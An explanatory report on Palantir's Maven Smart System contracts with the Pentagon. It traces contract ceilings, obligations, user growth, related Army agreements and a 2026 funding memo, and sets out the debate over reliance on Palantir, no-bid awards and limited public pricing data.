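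Without the AI Arsenal, the 2027 total falls to $12.5 billion, and MSS and the Joint Fires Network account for 18% of it. That is closer to Maven's share in 2020. The true figure for Maven could be higher because the NGA's spending on computer-vision models is not public.

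## Palantir's Maven Smart System contract

Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System (MSS) mainly under one five-year contract, which lets the Pentagon order up to $1.275 billion of software and related work. By September 2025, when the public contract record last changed, the Pentagon had obligated $292.7 million, or 23% of the ceiling. A second, smaller contract covers the military services, and the Pentagon has begun to buy some MSS work under a much larger Army agreement with Palantir.

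### Before the 2024 contract

The US military was using Palantir's software before Project Maven began. Lawfare reports that Drew Cukor, who later led the project, helped introduce it in Afghanistan in 2011, and that it had 250 users within eight weeks. Combining data from different sources in the software showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times. After Google left Maven, Palantir became the main company integrating the program's software, according to CSIS.

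Palantir's revenue from Maven before 2024 is harder to trace. In its record of the current contract, HigherGov describes it as a follow-on to an "other transaction", an agreement that lets the Pentagon pay for prototypes outside its ordinary purchasing rules. The record does not include the price of the prototype work.

Palantir is also missing from the most detailed public account of Maven's early contracts, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). It covers five awards from September 2018 to February 2020, which the Maven team arranged with help from the Army Research Laboratory. ECS Federal, through which Google had worked, won three contracts, MORSE Corporation won one, and Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners received a cooperative agreement. Palantir may have been a subcontractor on one of these awards,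 or the Pentagon may have paid it only under the separate prototype agreement.

The inspector general found that officials had monitored all five awards properly. They met the contractors every week, and the Maven team reviewed all the contract financial reports weekly. But the team had not documented its methods, which raised the risk of lapses as the program grew and staff changed. The warning was timely because the Pentagon split Maven between agencies later that year.

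By the time the evaluation came out in January 2022, the team had written down its procedures and produced a guide to Maven's purchasing, so the inspector general closed that recommendation. A second recommendation, that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider adopting the team's methods more widely, remained open. The evaluation tested whether officials followed the rules for supervising contractors, not whether the government got a good price. It predates the main MSS contract by more than two years.

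### From $480 million to $1.275 billion

The Pentagon announced the main contract, number W911QX-24-D-0012, on 29 May 2024, with a ceiling of $480 million over five years. Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland is the buyer. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America, funds the contract. The Army sought a bid only from Palantir because of the earlier prototype work, according to the contract record.

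The contract first covered Central Command, European Command, Indo-Pacific Command, Northern Command and Transportation Command. Members of the Joint Staff, which supports the military's most senior officers, would also have access. Albon reported that Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defense growth, described the award as the move from experiments to production and said users would range from analysts on remote islands to leaders at the Pentagon.

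The Pentagon is mainly buying software licenses, but the contract also covers developing a prototype user interface. Prices are fixed, so Palantir absorbs any cost overruns and keeps any savings.

In September 2024 Palantir announced the second contract, worth up to $99,804,561 over five years. The Army Research Laboratory awarded it to give the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps easier access to MSS. The contract also covers supporting software and hardware, according to the official notice on HigherGov's *Tradewinds Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2024). It has its own number and ceiling, so its $99.8 million is not part of the $1.275 billion.

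On 20 May 2025 the Army added $795 million to the ceiling of the main contract, raising it by 166%. The end date stayed at 28 May 2029. The Pentagon's notice, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *US Army awards $795M Mod to Palantir contract*, describes the purchase as software licenses and says funding will be determined with each order. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the regional and other joint commands were making more use of MSS to direct operations, and that the Army and the CDAO had "increased capacity" to meet the demand.

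The Army explained at the time that it had only made room for future orders. Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, treated that capacity as spending and wrote that the Pentagon was "set to increase spending".

### Orders against the ceiling

Nearly all the public evidence of spending commitments on the main contract comes from its first order. Voidly (2026), a site that republishes federal spending records, shows that the Pentagon had obligated $292,680,689 on that order by 15 September 2025. HigherGov gives the same total, rounded, for the whole contract. It lists the full value of the orders as $328.9 million, which leaves $36.2 million that the Pentagon had ordered but not yet obligated. One sentence on HigherGov's page describes the entire $328.9 million as "obligated", but its own breakdown contradicts this.

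Spread evenly over five years, the $1.275 billion ceiling would come to $255 million a year. The first order ran until 31 May 2026, about two years after the contract began. Its obligations averaged less, at roughly $146 million a year, or $164 million if the Pentagon later funded the rest of the order.

At that pace, five years of MSS would cost about $730 million to $820 million. The original $480 million would have run out well before 2029, so the Pentagon needed a higher ceiling even to keep buying at the same rate. The new ceiling also left about $450 million to $540 million for growth.

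The military services used their smaller contract faster. Voidly lists $70.7 million in obligations by September 2025, or 71% of the ceiling within a year of the award. The Marine Corps may account for some of this. On 15 August 2025 it finalized a service-wide license, working with the Army Research Laboratory and other offices, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The announcement does not give a price.

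The Pentagon had obligated about $363 million across the two contracts by September 2025, or 26% of their combined ceiling. These records are too old to show the effect of the war with Iran. Both orders were due to end by June 2026, but MSS use kept rising after that, so the Pentagon almost certainly extended the orders or bought access another way.

There is no public sign that the Pentagon has raised the main contract's ceiling again or replaced the contract. In September 2026 Harper still cited the 2025 increase as the latest change. But the ceiling may soon be too low, because existing orders had already left only about $946 million available under it, and more than $1.5 billion was requested for MSS access in fiscal 2027.

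If Congress provides the money and most of it goes to Palantir, the Pentagon will need to raise this contract's $1.275 billion ceiling or use another contract, such as the Army's existing enterprise agreement with Palantir. MSS could therefore cost more than $1.275 billion by 2029.

### Why the ceiling gives no price per user

In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said Maven had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January. By September 2026 MSS had passed 100,000 users, and the Pentagon was extending it to every command and to the National Guard Bureau, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official.

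Dividing the $1.275 billion ceiling by these user counts gives $63,750 per user in 2025 and $12,750 in 2026. This 80% fall is not evidence of a change in Palantir's prices, because the ceiling stayed the same while the number of users grew. The ceiling also covers five years, and most of it had not been ordered at the last public count. Some users get access through the services' contract instead.

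Actual orders would be a better basis, but they would not give a reliable price either. Some of the money pays for development work. Under an enterprise license like the Marine Corps', which can cover a whole organization, an extra user may cost the government little or nothing. The user counts also may not match the orders. Whitworth's figure covered more than 35 military software tools and may include people who used the NGA's Maven models without an MSS account. Calculating a real price would require knowing the number of licenses in each order, how long they last and what support is included.

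### Two Palantir sums that are not the Maven contract

On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement merged 75 contracts into one, removed resellers' fees and set discounts for larger purchases, according to the U.S. Army. Other parts of the Pentagon can use it too. The Army said the $10 billion was a maximum and not a commitment. HigherGov's copy of the contract record, last updated three weeks after the signing, listed $13.8 million in orders.

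The agreement covers Palantir's commercial products in general. According to HigherGov, its orders include $68.9 million for Army Vantage, a separate data analytics platform, and up to $3.2 million for MSS, ordered by Army Sustainment Command in January 2026. Govly's *Palantir USG Delivery Order for MSS Field Service Support at Fort Knox* lists another order, which provided $188,093 for support staff in March. These two MSS orders are tiny compared with the main contract, but a search of that contract alone will miss them.

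The second sum comes from "Funding Palantir", a one-page memo that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 4 August 2026. He directed the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through March 2027, and to look for more money through the end of 2028. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, reported that the memo did not name the products or the budget accounts that would pay for them.

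Feinberg praised Palantir for helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining munitions. That sounds more like a use of the company's manufacturing software than of MSS. The amount is close to the $240 million the Pentagon planned to spend on MSS and related work in fiscal 2026, but nothing in the memo connects the two.

| Date | Maximum | What it is | Does it pay for MSS? | Source |
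|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million | Main MSS contract, original ceiling | Yes | Albon |
| September 2024 | $99.8 million | Contract for the military services | Yes | Palantir |
| May 2025 | $1.275 billion | Main MSS contract, current ceiling | Yes, and it includes the original $480 million | HigherGov |
| July 2025 | $10 billion | Army enterprise agreement | In small part so far | U.S. Army |
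| August 2026 | $243.9 million | Memo on unspecified services | Unknown, probably not | Vincent |

### The dispute over reliance on Palantir

The first argument for buying MSS is demand from its users. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was using the software by March 2026. The Marine Corps bought its license within five months of a request from its operating forces. Growing wartime use is stronger evidence of the software's value than a successful demonstration would be, although the Pentagon's leaders were also ordering the services to adopt it.

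Supporters also argue that MSS saves the military from running many older systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying it had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. If the Pentagon has stopped paying for those systems, the net cost of MSS is lower than the value of its contracts. Calculating the savings would require a list of the retired systems and their yearly costs.

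Stanley has also credited MSS with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. This shows how heavily commanders relied on the software, but not how many of the strikes they could have carried out without it or whether they chose the right targets.

Critics worry about keeping so much military data on one company's platform. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) lists security, oversight and the difficulty of switching to another supplier among their concerns. Supporters reply that Palantir's software works with existing systems, so the military can modernize faster than by building everything from scratch. Clark has said the company intends to connect MSS to any new sensor or AI tool the government wants to include.

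That openness lets the Pentagon change the tools that run on MSS but does little to make MSS itself easier to replace. Each new tool or data source that engineers connect may make MSS more expensive to leave. The Pentagon would be in a stronger position if it could move its data and workflows to a competitor at a known cost before the main contract ends in 2029.

The contract accounts for less of Palantir's revenue than its ceiling suggests. Palantir reported $809 million in US government revenue for the second quarter of 2026, up 90% from a year earlier, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026). Obligations on the first MSS order averaged about $37 million a quarter, less than 5% of that revenue. The share may be higher now, since these obligations predate the surge in users.

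The lack of competition extends beyond MSS. Federal agencies have obligated $3.2 billion to Palantir since 2024, about half of it through contracts awarded without competing bids, Defense One reported, citing data from the contract tracker GovTribe. Federal rules allow such contracts for reasons that include urgency and follow-on work, but Feinberg gave no reason in his August memo.

Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed to the law that requires a written justification, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. Williams acknowledged that the memo might only be a request to subordinates for ideas. A Pentagon official called the memo "standard practice" and said the department sent similar ones about many other companies, but declined to give DefenseScoop any examples. The memo directs staff to find money,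 so officials could still provide the justification when they award a contract.

Some critics also see a conflict of interest. The Next Web, citing ProPublica's database of financial disclosures, reported that at least 100 administration officials had investments in Palantir, and that President Donald Trump had disclosed holding at least $1 million. Feinberg's disclosures list no investment in Palantir. These holdings do not show that anyone steered a contract to the company, but they make it more important to have a clear public record of why it won each award.

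That record remains limited. Much of the information about Palantir's prices and military work is reportedly classified, and in 2025 officials would not tell DefenseScoop which units would get the new licenses. CSIS notes that the government and its suppliers now share more about MSS than ever, including video demonstrations. They have disclosed much more about what the software can do than about what each license costs. Keeping targets and data sources secret has an obvious military purpose, but it is less clear why the Pentagon could not publish the total number of licenses and their average price.
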